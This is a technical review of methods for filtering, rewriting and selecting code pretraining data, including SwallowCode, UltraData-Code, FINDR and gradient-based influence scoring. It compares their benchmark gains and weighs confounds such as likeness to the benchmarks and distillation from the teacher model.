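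The researchers then had Llama-3.3-70B, a much larger model, rate each file on ten criteria based on Google's Python style guide, such as descriptive names, helpful docstrings and functions with a single responsibility. They removed files that scored below 6, found little improvement and went back to the linted data.

In the next stage, style rewriting, the same model was given the same ten criteria and asked to improve each file. It added docstrings and type hints (notes on the kinds of values a function accepts and returns), chose better names and split up long functions.

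When the researchers examined models trained on these files, they saw three recurring problems: calls to functions that did not exist, needlessly slow algorithms, and trivial programs. To address these, they added a second stage, self-contained rewriting, in which they instructed Llama-3.3-70B to make each file work without outside code, replace inefficient algorithms, and turn trivial snippets into more instructive examples. They had first tried to combine the two stages in a single prompt with 19 instructions, but the model followed only some of them.

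| Python data in the training mix | HumanEval pass@1 (%) | HumanEval+ pass@1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The Stack v2 subset | 36.9 | 31.4 |
| After the syntax filter | 37.9 | 31.1 |
| After the linter filter | 39.5 | 33.2 |
| Linter filter, then model scoring | 39.5 | 34.0 |
| Linter filter, then style rewriting | 48.6 | 41.1 |
| Both rewriting stages (SwallowCode) | 54.0 | 48.1 |
| Stack-Edu | 37.0 | 32.0 |

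Style rewriting added 7 to 9 points, and self-contained rewriting added another 5 to 7. All the filtering together added 2 to 3. Some of the smallest differences may be noise, because the SwallowCode model's HumanEval score varied between 52.3% and 54.0% over its last four checkpoints. The gains from rewriting are much larger than that variation.

Llama-3.1-8B scored 17.0 points higher on HumanEval and 16.1 points higher on HumanEval+ when trained on SwallowCode than when trained on Stack-Edu. Stack-Edu did no better than the Python data from The Stack v2, although its filter had raised the Python score by 5 points in the SmolLM2 experiment. That experiment used a smaller model that had been trained mostly on web text, whereas Llama-3.1-8B could already program. The comparison data also came from different versions of The Stack v2, so the two results don't directly contradict each other.

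In a shorter experiment with Alibaba's Qwen2-7B, SwallowCode beat Stack-Edu by 10.3 points on both benchmarks, so its advantage is not limited to Llama.

Fujii and colleagues estimate that the style stage of rewriting took 23,703 hours on H100 graphics processors, about 15 times as many as one of their training runs. Scoring took 19,477 hours, and on that basis they judged rewriting the better use of computing time. But they used the 70-billion-parameter model to score every file, so the comparison overstates how much computing time scoring needs. A small scorer like ByteDance's would have needed far less, though it would not have increased the gain from scoring.

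### Which properties matter

The scoring and style-rewriting experiments used the same teacher and the same ten criteria, but scoring gained less than a point and rewriting gained 7 to 9. This suggests that the properties the criteria describe can matter a great deal even when selecting for them achieves little. Perhaps few public files do well on all ten, so even the best selection falls short of a rewrite. Filtering also discards whatever a model could have learned from the rejected files, while rewriting keeps much of it.

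An experiment by Fujii and colleagues supports this explanation. They trained a model on an equal mixture of linted files and style-rewritten versions of those files. It scored 41.2% on HumanEval, much closer to the 39.5% for linted files alone than to the 48.6% for rewritten files alone. The run trained only on rewritten files reached 41.3% a fifth of the way through training, when it had seen fewer than half as many rewritten tokens as the mixed run saw in total. The files that weren't rewritten seem to have cancelled much of the benefit, as one would expect if the model picks up the prevailing style of its data. This evidence is only suggestive, because there was just one run of each kind.

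HumanEval also favours this style. Each problem consists of the first line of a function and a docstring, and the model has to write the body. Style rewriting gives many more training files the same layout, so some of the gain may come from practice with the format, which would help less on tasks that look different.

On MBPP, however, style rewriting lowered the score by about 10 points. Fujii and colleagues attribute the drop to function names. MBPP's tests call functions by unconventional names such as `is_Power_Of_Two`, but the model had learned to write `is_power_of_two`, so the tests couldn't find the function. They concluded that MBPP hides the model's real ability and left it out of their evaluation. Their explanation is convincing up to a point, but the same habit would also be a problem for a programmer who needs a function with a specific name. Correcting the names before running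 the tests would have shown whether they account for the whole drop.

Jain, Zhang and colleagues had separated some of these properties two years before SwallowCode, in *LLM-Assisted Code Cleaning For Training Accurate Code Generators* (2023). Their supervised fine-tuning data consisted of programming contest problems, each with several human solutions. GPT-3.5 first renamed a solution's variables, then split the program into small helper functions, and finally added a plan in plain English at the top. After each change to the code, they ran the problem's tests and rejected any version that failed. They succeeded with 94% of the 98,582 programs from CodeContests, one of their two datasets. The other was APPS, which sorts its problems by difficulty.

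They then fine-tuned CodeLlama-7B, a code model from Meta, on each version of the data:

| Solutions used for fine-tuning | APPS introductory, pass@1 (%) | APPS interview, pass@1 (%) | CodeContests, pass@100 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 18.7 | 3.4 | 10.9 |
| Renamed | 19.2 | 4.0 | 10.5 |
| Renamed and split into functions | 22.7 | 4.2 | 12.4 |
| Renamed, split and with a plan | 22.1 | 3.7 | 10.8 |
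| Written from scratch by GPT-3.5 | 21.1 | 4.1 | not tested |

Better names alone made little difference. Most of the improvement came from splitting programs into functions, and training on 15% of the restructured data worked about as well as training on all of the original data. A helper function names one step of a solution, and the same steps recur across problems. Functions for searching a graph, building a graph or finding a greatest common divisor appeared in 3% to 8% of the programs, so the model could learn them from many examples.

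The plans did not help further, apparently because many were vague or wrong. The model had learned to follow plans but not to write good ones. When Jain and colleagues gave it correct plans for 109 test problems, its pass@100 was 28.1%, compared with 15.4% when it wrote its own.

SwallowCode's second stage is harder to interpret because it changed several things at once. The gain of 5 to 7 points could come from making files self-contained, using faster algorithms or replacing trivial code, and no experiment here tests these changes separately. Two of them address missing context and trivial content, which Gunasekar's team named as faults of public code in 2023.

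### Better data or a better teacher?

Rewriting may also work by passing on the teacher's knowledge. Llama-3.3-70B writes much better code than the 8-billion-parameter model trained on its output. When it replaces a slow algorithm with a fast one, the new file contains an idea that the original programmer may not have had. In the second stage, its instructions also allowed it to replace simple code with something more educational. The average file grew from 548 to 835 tokens. If so, SwallowCode is partly a form of distillation, in which a small model learns by imitating a larger one, and its results are weaker evidence about the effect of code quality than they seem.

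Fujii and colleagues reply that the student cannot be copying the teacher's skill at following instructions, because their data contains only code and no pairs of requests and answers. But the student could still be copying the teacher's programming skill, since a model can learn a better algorithm from a plain source file just as well as from an answer to a question.

Their second reply addresses the concern that the teacher may have memorized benchmark problems and put them into the rewritten files. They searched SwallowCode for HumanEval prompts and found no exact copies and no file with a Jaccard similarity of 0.8 or more. The search would have found exact copies, but the similarity test can miss near copies if it compares a short prompt with a whole file. For example, a file of 500 shingles that contains 90 of a prompt's 100 has a similarity of only 90/510, or 0.18.

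They also tested for memorization with GSM-Plus, a mathematics benchmark published after the teacher's training data ends. A model trained on mathematical text rewritten by Llama-3.3-70B scored 46.5, compared with 35.8 for the original text. This is good evidence that rewriting does more than leak old test questions, though it doesn't rule out that the teacher passed on general mathematical skill. The experiment also doesn't directly test for leakage from HumanEval, which dates from 2021.

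The contest experiments by Jain and colleagues address the objection more directly. GPT-3.5 could solve only about half of the training problems from scratch, but it could restructure nearly all of the human solutions, so the restructured data included correct solutions to many problems that GPT-3.5 had failed to solve itself. Fine-tuning on this data gave better results on the introductory problems than fine-tuning on GPT-3.5's own solutions (22.7% against 21.1%), but almost equal results on the interview problems. The comparison is not perfectly fair, since GPT-3.5's own solutions covered fewer problems.

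Restructured examples also helped without training. CodeLlama solved 17.5% of the introductory problems when its prompt included two restructured examples, and 14.2% when it included the original versions of the same two. Two examples can show a model how to organize a program, though they can hardly teach it much about algorithms.

Other evidence is consistent with the teacher having an influence. On a subset of the data, rewriting with GPT-4 Turbo instead of GPT-3.5 raised pass@10 from 33.0% to 34.3%. A stronger teacher may add more knowledge, or it may just restructure the data more cleanly. Qin and colleagues tried to keep new knowledge out by asking a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model from Alibaba to remove noise from mathematical texts and reorganize the steps without changing the meaning. The score on MATH, a set of difficult problems, still rose from 38.0% to 45.0%, although a prompt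 cannot guarantee that a model adds no new knowledge.

The objection is therefore weaker for SwallowCode's style rewriting than for its self-contained stage. Style rewriting resembles the restructuring that worked in the contest experiments, so much of its gain probably comes from the form of the code, including its likeness to HumanEval. But Fujii and colleagues did not test whether the rewritten files still behaved like the originals, so style rewriting may also have added some new content. The self-contained stage was partly meant to add new content, and the teacher's knowledge probably accounts for a good share of its gain.

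A clearer test would have a model rewrite its own training data. The result would matter most to the developers of the strongest models, who have no stronger model to use as a teacher. Fujii and colleagues avoided student models close to the frontier because they expected extra data to improve them only marginally, so their results don't show how much rewriting would help such models.

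## Selecting code for algorithmic content and likeness to the target task

Quality scores mostly measure how well a file is written. A neat module that validates web forms can score as well as a neat shortest-path routine, although a model learns very different things from each. Some developers therefore select files by what the code computes, choosing either algorithmic code in general or code that resembles the tasks they want the model to perform.

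OpenCoder selected algorithmic files by keyword and found that adding them improved code generation. But keyword matching misses algorithms that the code doesn't name. For example, a search for "binary search" would miss a `find` function that performs one without using the phrase. Tu and colleagues replaced keyword matching with trained classifiers in L2, the stage of UltraData-Code that follows L1 cleaning.

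### Seven file roles and a relevance score

The L2 selector first assigns each file a role according to its main job:

| Role | What the file mainly does |
|---|---|
| ALGO | Implements algorithms or core data structures for abstract problems |
| DATA | Transforms, analyzes or learns from data |
| WEB | Handles network requests or defines online services |
| TOOL | Provides scripts, utilities or reusable components (also the default) |
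| TEST | Checks that other code works |
| CONFIG | Declares settings, constants or data layouts |
| EXCLUDE | Contains generated, repetitive or no real code |

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash labeled a sample of 50,000 files in each language. The instructions it was given defined ALGO narrowly, excluding programs that read files, connect to a database or use a framework.

To extend the labels to the whole corpus, a small open model turned every file into an embedding, a list of 1,024 numbers that is similar for files with similar content. A small neural network then learned to predict a file's role from its embedding. Computing the embeddings takes the most compute, but it happens only once per file because the later classifiers reuse them.

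In the Python pool, ALGO files made up 3.70% of files and only 1.68% of tokens, while TOOL files made up more than half of both. Tu and colleagues trained a separate copy of their model for 10 billion tokens on each role except EXCLUDE. The copy trained on ALGO files did best on the Python benchmarks.

Keeping only ALGO files would lose a lot of algorithmic code, since a web service may contain a scheduling algorithm and a data script may contain a clustering routine. The team therefore trained a second classifier to score algorithmic relevance. A sampled file x counted as a positive example if either of two cues applied:

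y(x) = 1 if role(x) = ALGO or h(x) = 1, and 0 otherwise

Here h(x) is a heuristic cue, a set of rules for detecting telltale functions, libraries and control-flow patterns in files with other roles. GPT-5.5 wrote the rules for each language. In the Python sample, they nearly doubled the number of positive examples.

The relevance classifier uses the embedding together with a numerical summary of the file's path, because a folder called `algorithms` is a useful clue. The team removed the names of known benchmarks from the paths so that the classifier couldn't rely on them. Its score A(x) runs from 0 to 1 and estimates how much a file resembles the positive examples, but doesn't measure whether training on the file helps.

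A third model predicts a quality score Q(x) from 0 to 10, using ratings made with Seed-Coder's prompt. The selector keeps a file only if it meets all three conditions:

keep(x) = 1 if role(x) ≠ EXCLUDE and A(x) ≥ τ and Q(x) ≥ 3

The relevance threshold τ differs by language. Each threshold had to keep at least 80% of the ALGO files and produce a selection in which at least 85% of files had positive labels. The team chose 0.85 for Python. Across 11 languages, the selector kept about 12% of L1's files, or 400 billion tokens.

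The `find` function would probably pass easily, but the four-line `merge_asof` script probably would not, because it calls a library function and has almost no problem-solving logic of its own.

### How much the selector gained

All of the team's experiments continued the pretraining of the same 1.3-billion-parameter model, which had already seen 1.3 trillion tokens. In the Python comparison, each copy received another 10 billion tokens. The average below covers HumanEval, MBPP and their stricter EvalPlus versions:

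| Python training data | HumanEval (%) | MBPP (%) | EvalPlus average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unselected L1 | 18.29 | 36.51 | 25.22 |
| Quality condition only | 18.29 | 34.13 | 24.03 |
| Relevance condition only | 31.10 | 48.68 | 37.14 |
| Relevance and quality | 30.49 | 48.68 | 36.79 |
| Relevance, with EXCLUDE files removed | 32.93 | 48.41 | 38.30 |
| All three conditions | 43.29 | 49.21 | 43.13 |

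Selecting for relevance alone added 11.9 points, while selecting for quality alone added nothing. This is a poor test of quality selection, however, because 92.26% of the Python files passed the quality threshold of 3. The quality-only model therefore trained on almost the same data as the model trained without selection, so their scores should be similar.

A strict quality filter does much better. The Python part of Stack-Edu, which a classifier selected for educational value, reached 34.67% in the same setup, fairly close to relevance alone. This comparison isn't clean either, because Stack-Edu comes from a different crawl, but it suggests that relevance has a much smaller advantage over quality than the 13 points between the two rows in the table.

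The last row is also hard to explain, because adding the quality condition to relevance alone lowered the average slightly, but adding it after removing EXCLUDE files raised the average by 4.8 points. Nearly all of that gain came from HumanEval, where the model solved 71 problems instead of 54. Tu and colleagues conclude that the conditions work best together. But they report only one run per setting, so chance could explain part of the jump. The gain from relevance is therefore better established than the extra 6 points from the other two conditions.

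The main effect also held on a second corpus, The Stack v3, where the same method raised the Python average from 28.99% to 41.87%.

The researchers then trained on all 11 languages, giving the selected and unselected data the same mix of languages. They also tried replacing half of the L2 tokens with L3, a set of exercises that a language model wrote from L2 files:

| Training data | EvalPlus, 10B tokens (%) | MultiPL-E, 10B tokens (%) | EvalPlus, 100B tokens (%) | MultiPL-E, 100B tokens (%) |
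|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unselected L1 | 23.62 | 15.25 | 26.97 | 18.16 |
| Stack-Edu | 27.05 | 17.33 | 37.09 | 21.44 |
| Selected L2 | 31.42 | 20.38 | 46.95 | 27.15 |
| Half L2, half L3 | 39.84 | 28.45 | 57.06 | 39.54 |

At 10 billion tokens, selection raised the EvalPlus score less than in the Python experiment, probably because only a quarter of the tokens were Python. The benefit of selection grew with more training. When the number of tokens increased tenfold, the score rose by 3.4 points with unselected data and 15.5 points with selected data.

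### Turning algorithms into exercises

To build L3, Tu and colleagues gave 81 million ALGO files to DeepSeek-V4-Flash, one at a time. In a single response, the model had to write a programming task inspired by the file but understandable without it, an analysis of the algorithm, a solution and tests. For Python, the solution had to be a function with a docstring, and the tests had to be standalone assertions.

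The main experiments used only the task and the solution. In half of the examples, the task appeared as a comment or string above the code. In the rest, it appeared as ordinary text, with or without Markdown formatting around the solution. Including the analysis and tests lowered the average EvalPlus score at 10 billion tokens from 39.84% to 37.49%. The team attributes this drop to the fixed token budget, which then covers fewer tasks and solutions.

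Selection still mattered when these exercises were added. In the Python experiments, an equal mixture of L3 and unselected code reached 40.88%, less than selected code alone. Mixing L3 with selected code reached 46.43%.

The exercise format may matter less than the use of a strong teacher. When the team had a model rewrite the selected implementations instead of composing tasks, the mixture reached 45.93%, only half a point lower. As with SwallowCode, some of the gain probably comes from the teacher model's knowledge.

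In *CodeAlchemy*, Gupta, Prasad and Panda (2026) used OpenAI's open models to turn source files into five kinds of synthetic training data: improved versions of the files, benchmark-style exercises, developer requests with answers, longer conversations, and records of what programs do as they run. For the exercises, they wrote five templates modeled on prominent benchmarks and asked for new problems inspired by each file. They ran every exercise to check it and eliminated about 28%.

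Tu and colleagues' filter checked only that all four sections were present, so it kept 99.95% of L3's outputs. L3 may therefore contain many incorrect solutions, though its generator differs from CodeAlchemy's and their failure rates may also differ.

Even so, L3 did better in Tu and colleagues' comparison, where half the tokens in each mix came from L2. After 10 billion tokens, the mix with CodeAlchemy exercises scored 34.27% on EvalPlus, and the mix with L3 scored 39.84%. After 100 billion, the CodeAlchemy mix scored 46.20%, slightly below L2 alone, and the L3 mix scored 57.06%.

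The longer comparison probably puts CodeAlchemy at a disadvantage. Gupta and colleagues count 13 billion tokens of exercises, so filling half of a 100-billion-token run would take almost four passes through them. L3 has 63 billion tokens of tasks and solutions, enough to avoid repetition. The result therefore reflects the benefit of a larger supply as well as any difference in the exercises.

### FINDR: matching files to a target

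The L2 selector selects for algorithms regardless of the model's purpose. A developer who wants a model for data analysis may prefer to search for files similar to examples of that work. *FINDR* (Zhang and Wang, 2025) describes a way to do this that takes little compute and doesn't require a language model to read the corpus.

For Python, their target was DS-1000, the data-science benchmark. They set aside 105 of its 1,000 problems as examples of what to look for, and tested on the other 895. FINDR represents each file by counts of three kinds of features:

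- single words;
- pairs of adjacent words, which a hash function sorts into 100,000 buckets to avoid storing every possible pair;
- code features, which group related library calls, so that `np.zeros` and `np.ones` both count as creating an array.

The code features cover 8,721 Python expressions in 618 groups, which the researchers compiled with GPT-3.5.

FINDR then gives more importance to features that are typical of the target. Let φ be a feature's frequency in the target examples divided by its frequency in a sample of ordinary files, after a correction for the different sizes of the two sets. With the default settings, its importance is

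importance = min(0.75 + 0.25φ, 3)

A feature equally common in both sets gets an importance of 1, and one five times as common in the target gets 2. The cap of 3 prevents a rare variable name from dominating the score. Logistic regression then learns to separate the target examples from ordinary files. It is a simple classifier that adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability.

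Zhang and Wang call the result an influence score, but it measures how similar a file is to the target, not how the file changes the model being trained.

Scoring 47 million Python files took 3.5 hours on a GPU. BM25, a standard search formula based on word frequencies, took 760 CPU hours, which aren't directly comparable to GPU hours.

The researchers then continued the pretraining of two small models on the top-scoring 2% of files:

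| Python files used for training | DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B on DS-1000 (%) | Gemma-2B on DS-1000 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 15.1 | 10.1 |
| Random 2% | 14.7 | 10.9 |
| BM25's top 2% | 14.4 | 14.2 |
| FINDR's top 2% | 17.5 | 13.7 |

Training on random code barely changed either model, so the improvement came from the choice of files. BM25 did slightly better than FINDR on Gemma, Google's general-purpose model, but the files it selected were about six times as long, so training took more compute. Gemma trained on FINDR's selection also scored higher than CodeGemma (12.4%), a version of Gemma that Google had trained on 500 billion more tokens.

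FINDR would probably rank the `merge_asof` script much higher than L2 would, because short scripts that call pandas are close to what DS-1000 tests. This is the advantage of naming a target, but the result applies mainly to that target. Zhang and Wang ran a similar experiment with database queries, but they didn't test whether the Python selection helped or harmed other kinds of programming.

### Does the selected code just look like the exam?

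FINDR resembles its benchmark by design, and UltraData-Code may do the same less explicitly. Its L2 selector favors files with self-contained problem-solving logic, and HumanEval and MBPP consist of short, self-contained exercises. Tu and colleagues tested only on these exercises and their MultiPL-E translations, so the selector may have found code that suits such exercises but has little benefit for other programming.

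The team removed training text that overlapped with the benchmarks. This guards against copied questions but doesn't catch new exercises of the same type. L3 is especially close to the benchmarks, since its Python examples pair a short task with a documented function, much as HumanEval does. L2 consists of ordinary GitHub files, so its gain can't come from training on that format, though it may still come from training on the same kind of content.

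Gupta and colleagues' own experiments show how closely results can follow the form of the training data. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on each type separately. Besides the usual benchmarks, they used DevEval, a set of 1,488 developer requests about a given source file, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature. A judge model compared each answer with one from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the win rate is the share of comparisons in which the small model's answer scored higher, with ties counting half:

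| Training data | Tokens (billions) | HumanEval (%) | MBPP (%) | DevEval win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw code | 100 | 28.7 | 58.7 | 0 |
| Improved files | 125 | 41.5 | 11.9 | 0 |
| Benchmark-style exercises | 10 | 42.7 | 34.7 | 0.30 |
| Developer requests | 200 | 32.3 | 41.3 | 6.73 |
| Conversations | 250 | 40.2 | 46.6 | 6.25 |

The exercises gave the best HumanEval score with by far the fewest tokens, but barely helped on DevEval. The developer requests did well on DevEval and poorly on HumanEval. Each benchmark favors the training data it resembles. HumanEval's problems are similar to the exercises, and the researchers made DevEval's questions with the same method as the developer requests. Selecting data by only one of these benchmarks would therefore lead to opposite choices, depending on which one was used.

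The best controlled evidence on this objection comes from general text. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), a study from Apple, selected web pages by their similarity to benchmark questions and trained 7-billion-parameter models on 1.4 trillion tokens. Matching pages to ten standard benchmarks gave an average score of 66.5% on those ten, compared with 64.8% for an established quality filter. On 39 other benchmarks, the quality filter scored higher, at 46.3% compared with 44.2% for the matched pages.

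Matching the pages to the 39 varied benchmarks worked better. The resulting model scored 46.4% on them and 65.0% on the ten it had not targeted, which was at least as good as the quality filter on both sets. Selecting for likeness doesn't have to make a model narrow if the targets are diverse, but HumanEval and MBPP are much less diverse than those 39 benchmarks.

Only part of the benefit of benchmark-like data comes from familiarity with the format. Gupta and colleagues took one model trained on a mixture of their synthetic data and another trained on raw code, and fine-tuned both on the same 5 million Python tasks. This should have removed the first model's advantage if it came only from familiarity with exercises. Instead, its lead on HumanEval shrank from 15.2 points to 6.7, and it also led on LiveCodeBench, by 26.1% to 19.8%. The benefit therefore carries over to harder algorithmic problems,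 but the comparison did not test ordinary software work.

### What a test on whole repositories would need

The usual test of such work is SWE-bench. *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) describes it as 2,294 real issues from 12 Python projects, which a model can resolve only by understanding a whole codebase. As *SERA* (2026) explains, the model works as an agent, reading and editing the project's files until it has a fix. The fix counts if the previously failing tests pass and no other test breaks. SWE-bench Verified is a subset in which people have checked that the tasks are solvable and the tests are valid.

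Researchers could settle the objection by continuing to pretrain one model on L1 and an identical copy on L2, fine-tuning both as agents in the same way, and comparing them on SWE-bench. Tu and colleagues did not run this test.

NVIDIA has run one like it on very different data. In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model on an extra 100 billion tokens of whole repositories, code changes with their discussions, build logs and recordings of agents at work. They kept a repository only if enough of its files, usually at least 20%, imported one another. This rule discards collections of standalone exercises and scripts, a likely source of the self-contained algorithms that L2 favors.

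After identical fine-tuning, the model with the extra stage solved 63.5% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 59.7% for the model without it. Most of the gain came from the agent recordings, as the repositories and other human-made data alone raised the score to only 60.5%. Since whole repositories added less than a point, isolated algorithm files may not add much either, though the result could differ with another model or a shorter fine-tuning stage.

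Tests that take less compute are not a safe substitute for testing the agent itself. Singhal and colleagues also scored their models before fine-tuning, on tasks such as completing code that depends on other files and tracking a file through many edits. The extra training improved these scores, but they did not reliably predict which data would produce the better agent. HumanEval resembles agent work less than these tests do, so there is little reason to expect it to predict better.

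*SWE-Universe* (2026) reports a larger gain from agent recordings, with scores on SWE-bench Verified rising from 50.3% to over 61% during training. The training data again resembled the test, since both involve agent tasks.

Agent results also depend on the harness, the software that gives the model its tools and instructions. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA reports that extra training on software-engineering data made no clear difference to a larger model's SWE-bench results in one harness, but raised its SWE-bench Verified score by 8.6 points on average across five others. Comparing L1 and L2 would therefore require several harnesses and a larger model than the 1.3-billion-parameter one Tu and colleagues used, which would probably solve too few issues to show a difference.

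## Measuring what an example does to the model

Unlike quality ratings, relevance scores and likeness to a benchmark, a file's influence score depends on the model that will train on it. The score is the closest practical approximation to informativeness, but it takes far more computing per file than a rating from a small classifier.

### The influence score

Let M be the current model, D a set of target examples and L(D | M) the model's average loss on them. Write A(M, x) for the model after one training step on example x. The influence score is the drop in loss:

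I(x) = L(D | M) − L(D | A(M, x))

If the loss on the target examples falls from 1.200 to 1.195, x scores 0.005. A negative score means the step made the model worse at the target.

A short derivation shows what determines the score. Plain gradient descent changes the model's parameters θ by −η∇ℓₓ, where ∇ℓₓ is the gradient of the loss on x and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. For a small step, the target loss changes by roughly its own gradient, ∇L_D, times the change in the parameters:

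L_D(θ − η∇ℓₓ) ≈ L_D(θ) − η ∇L_D · ∇ℓₓ

I(x) ≈ η ∇L_D · ∇ℓₓ

The dot product multiplies matching components of the two gradients and adds the results. It is large when both gradients are long and point the same way. Suppose a model has only two parameters, the target gradient is (3, 1) and η is 0.01:

| Example's gradient | Length | Dot product with (3, 1) | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, −1) | 2.2 | 6 − 1 = 5 | 0.05 |
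| (0.6, 0.2) | 0.6 | 1.8 + 0.2 = 2 | 0.02 |
| (−10, 30) | 31.6 | −30 + 30 = 0 | 0 |
| (−2, 1) | 2.2 | −6 + 1 = −5 | −0.05 |

The gradient (−10, 30) is by far the longest, but it is perpendicular to the target's, so the step changes the model a great deal without helping. The short gradient (0.6, 0.2) helps more because it points in the same direction as the target's. High-loss files often have large gradients, which is why high loss doesn't imply usefulness.

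This approximation ignores curvature, the change in the gradient during the step. Where the loss surface curves upward, curvature subtracts from the step's benefit an amount that grows with the square of the length of the example's gradient. If the curvature is 1 in every direction, the amount is ½η²|∇ℓₓ|². This is only 0.00025 for (2, −1) but 0.05 for (−10, 30), so the example with the longest gradient would do harm.

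Developers also rarely use plain gradient descent. Most use Adam, an optimizer that rescales each parameter's step by the size of its recent gradients. On the first step, Adam moves every parameter by the same distance, so (−10, 30) becomes (−1, 1) and its influence falls from 0 to −0.02. In *LESS*, Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024) therefore replaced the example's gradient with the step Adam would take. They also found that the dot product favored short examples, because averaging over many tokens shrinks a long example's gradient. To correct for this, they compared only the directions of the two vectors.

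### Selecting text by influence

LESS selects fine-tuning data for a stated task. Xia and colleagues briefly trained Llama-2-7B on a random 5% of about 270,000 instruction examples. They computed the gradient of every example in the full set at four points in this warm-up and compressed each gradient to 8,192 numbers. Then they kept the 5% of examples whose gradients best matched those of a few target examples.

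Training on the selected 5% of the data gave a score of 50.2% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 46.5% for a random 5% and 51.6% for all the data. On questions in nine languages, training on the selected data gave 56.2%, higher than the 54.0% for the full set. Computing the gradients took 48 hours on one A100 processor, but reusing them to choose data for a new target took less than a minute.

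Gradient-based selection can also find useful examples that look nothing like the target. For a Bengali question about a passage, word matching returned Bengali text from unrelated tasks, while LESS returned an English example that also required finding an answer in a passage. A method like FINDR, which compares words and library calls, would probably miss such a match.

In *MATES*, Yu, Das and Xiong (2024) applied influence to pretraining, where calculating a gradient for every document would take too much compute. They measured the one-step influence of each web page in a sample, trained BERT-base, a small text model, to predict these scores, and used its predictions to choose a fifth of the data for the next 10,000 training steps. Then they repeated the process with the updated model.

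These updates mattered because the scores changed quickly. One page about American football ranked near the top of 80,000 pages at step 20,000 but 22,998th at step 30,000. With regular updates, the predictions reached a rank correlation of about 0.7 with the measured scores. A 1-billion-parameter model averaged 47.5% on nine language tasks when trained on the selected pages, compared with 46.4% when trained on random pages. Selection used 11.5% of the total compute.

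Both methods add up individual scores as if examples didn't interact. Two copies of a helpful file therefore get the same high score, although training on the second improves the model much less than training on the first.

### Influence on a code model

Xing and colleagues tested whether the approach works for code, using the 1.1-billion-parameter model they had pretrained on 100 billion tokens. They measured influence on seven targets: HumanEval in Python, Java and C++, MBPP, DS-1000, the code-completion benchmark CrossCodeEval, and BIRD-SQL, which asks for database queries. Each target set contained up to 200 problems with solutions. CodeLlama-34B generated the solutions for HumanEval.

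Running generated programs after every training step would take too long, so the score uses the loss on these solutions instead. To test this substitute, the researchers compared loss with benchmark results at 20 points during pretraining. Lower loss went with better results, with rank correlations from 0.74 to 0.96. But both improve as training continues, and ordinary training loss correlated with the results nearly as strongly, at 0.72 to 0.91. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a tiny drop in loss caused by one file helps the model solve more problems.

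The main experiment is a better test. Xing and colleagues took 20,000 files that the model had not seen, 2,000 in each of ten languages, and scored each file by the effect of one training step on it. For every task, they continued training one copy of the model on the 10,000 files with the highest scores and another on the 10,000 with the lowest. They repeated the experiment five times. The top half gave better results on most tasks, so the ranking contains information about which files help.

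The experiment had no copy of the model trained on 10,000 random files. The researchers may have compared the top and bottom halves because that produces the widest gap, which makes a weak effect easier to detect. But a developer who doesn't select files would train on a mixture of both halves, so the more relevant comparison is between the top half and that mixture. If a few harmful files in the bottom half caused most of the gap, the top half would barely beat random selection.

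The targets also came from the benchmarks used in the final test, so the top half consists of files that lowered the loss on solutions to some of the same problems. This favors the method, and a developer who wants a generally capable model would probably gain less from it.

The scores also depended on when the researchers measured them. The table gives the rank correlation between scores at different points in pretraining:

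| Points compared (billions of tokens) | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| 20 and 40 | 0.56 |
| 20 and 60 | 0.37 |
| 20 and 80 | 0.29 |
| 20 and 100 | 0.26 |
| 60 and 80 | 0.60 |
| 80 and 100 | 0.69 |

A ranking made early in training is therefore a poor guide to what helps later, although the rankings become more stable. Clearly harmful files were ranked the most consistently. Of the files that scored at least half a standard deviation below average at 20 billion tokens, at least 79% were still in the harmful group at 100 billion. Removing such files once may be safer than trying to pick the best files in advance.

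Changing the target made even more difference. Scores for the three HumanEval languages correlated with one another at more than 0.50, but scores for DS-1000 correlated with them at −0.11, −0.38 and −0.26. Files that helped with short programming puzzles tended to make the model slightly worse at data science. The four Python targets had no notable correlation with one another, even though they shared a language. The four-line `merge_asof` script could therefore rank high for one Python benchmark and low for another.

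The averages for individual languages are stranger. The table gives mean influence in units of 0.0001, with the standard deviation in brackets:

| Language of the file | HumanEval Python | HumanEval C++ | BIRD-SQL | DS-1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | −2.8 (10.4) | −0.7 (7.1) | +0.5 (11.6) | −2.5 (22.8) |
| C++ | −1.7 (7.7) | −2.6 (10.1) | 0.0 (11.2) | −2.9 (15.4) |
| SQL | −0.5 (4.1) | −0.4 (3.6) | −3.1 (23.6) | −3.9 (12.0) |
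| AppleScript | +0.3 (5.8) | −0.6 (4.7) | −0.7 (12.9) | −2.1 (14.7) |

By this measure, a step on a single Python file made the model worse at Python on average, while a step on an AppleScript file made it slightly better. This doesn't mean that Python code is bad training data for Python. Curvature is a likely reason for the result. A single-file step is noisier than a normal training step, which averages over many files, and it probably disturbs the parameters for that file's own language most.

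Files in the same language as the target varied the most in their effect, from very helpful to very harmful, so choosing among them matters more than adding more of them.

### Perplexity and educational ratings

Perplexity takes much less compute to measure, since it needs one pass of a model over the file and no training. But discarding either the high-perplexity or the low-perplexity files would not have worked well for Xing and colleagues. On most tasks, average influence fell and then rose again as perplexity increased, so files in the middle helped least. On DS-1000 it rose and then fell, and on MBPP it rose steadily. The differences between perplexity groups were also small. Most groups had average influence scores between −0.0004 and 0, while individual files commonly differed by 0.001 or more.

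Perplexity also varies between programming languages. *The Fools are Certain; the Wise are Doubtful* (2025) reports low perplexity for Java and higher perplexity for Shell, and finds no evidence that a language's share of the training data explains such differences. A single perplexity cutoff for a corpus of several languages would therefore select partly by language.

GPT-4o's educational ratings did no better. Average influence varied little across ratings, with most values between −0.0003 and −0.0002, and the trend depended on the task. On HumanEval in Java, for example, influence rose with the rating.

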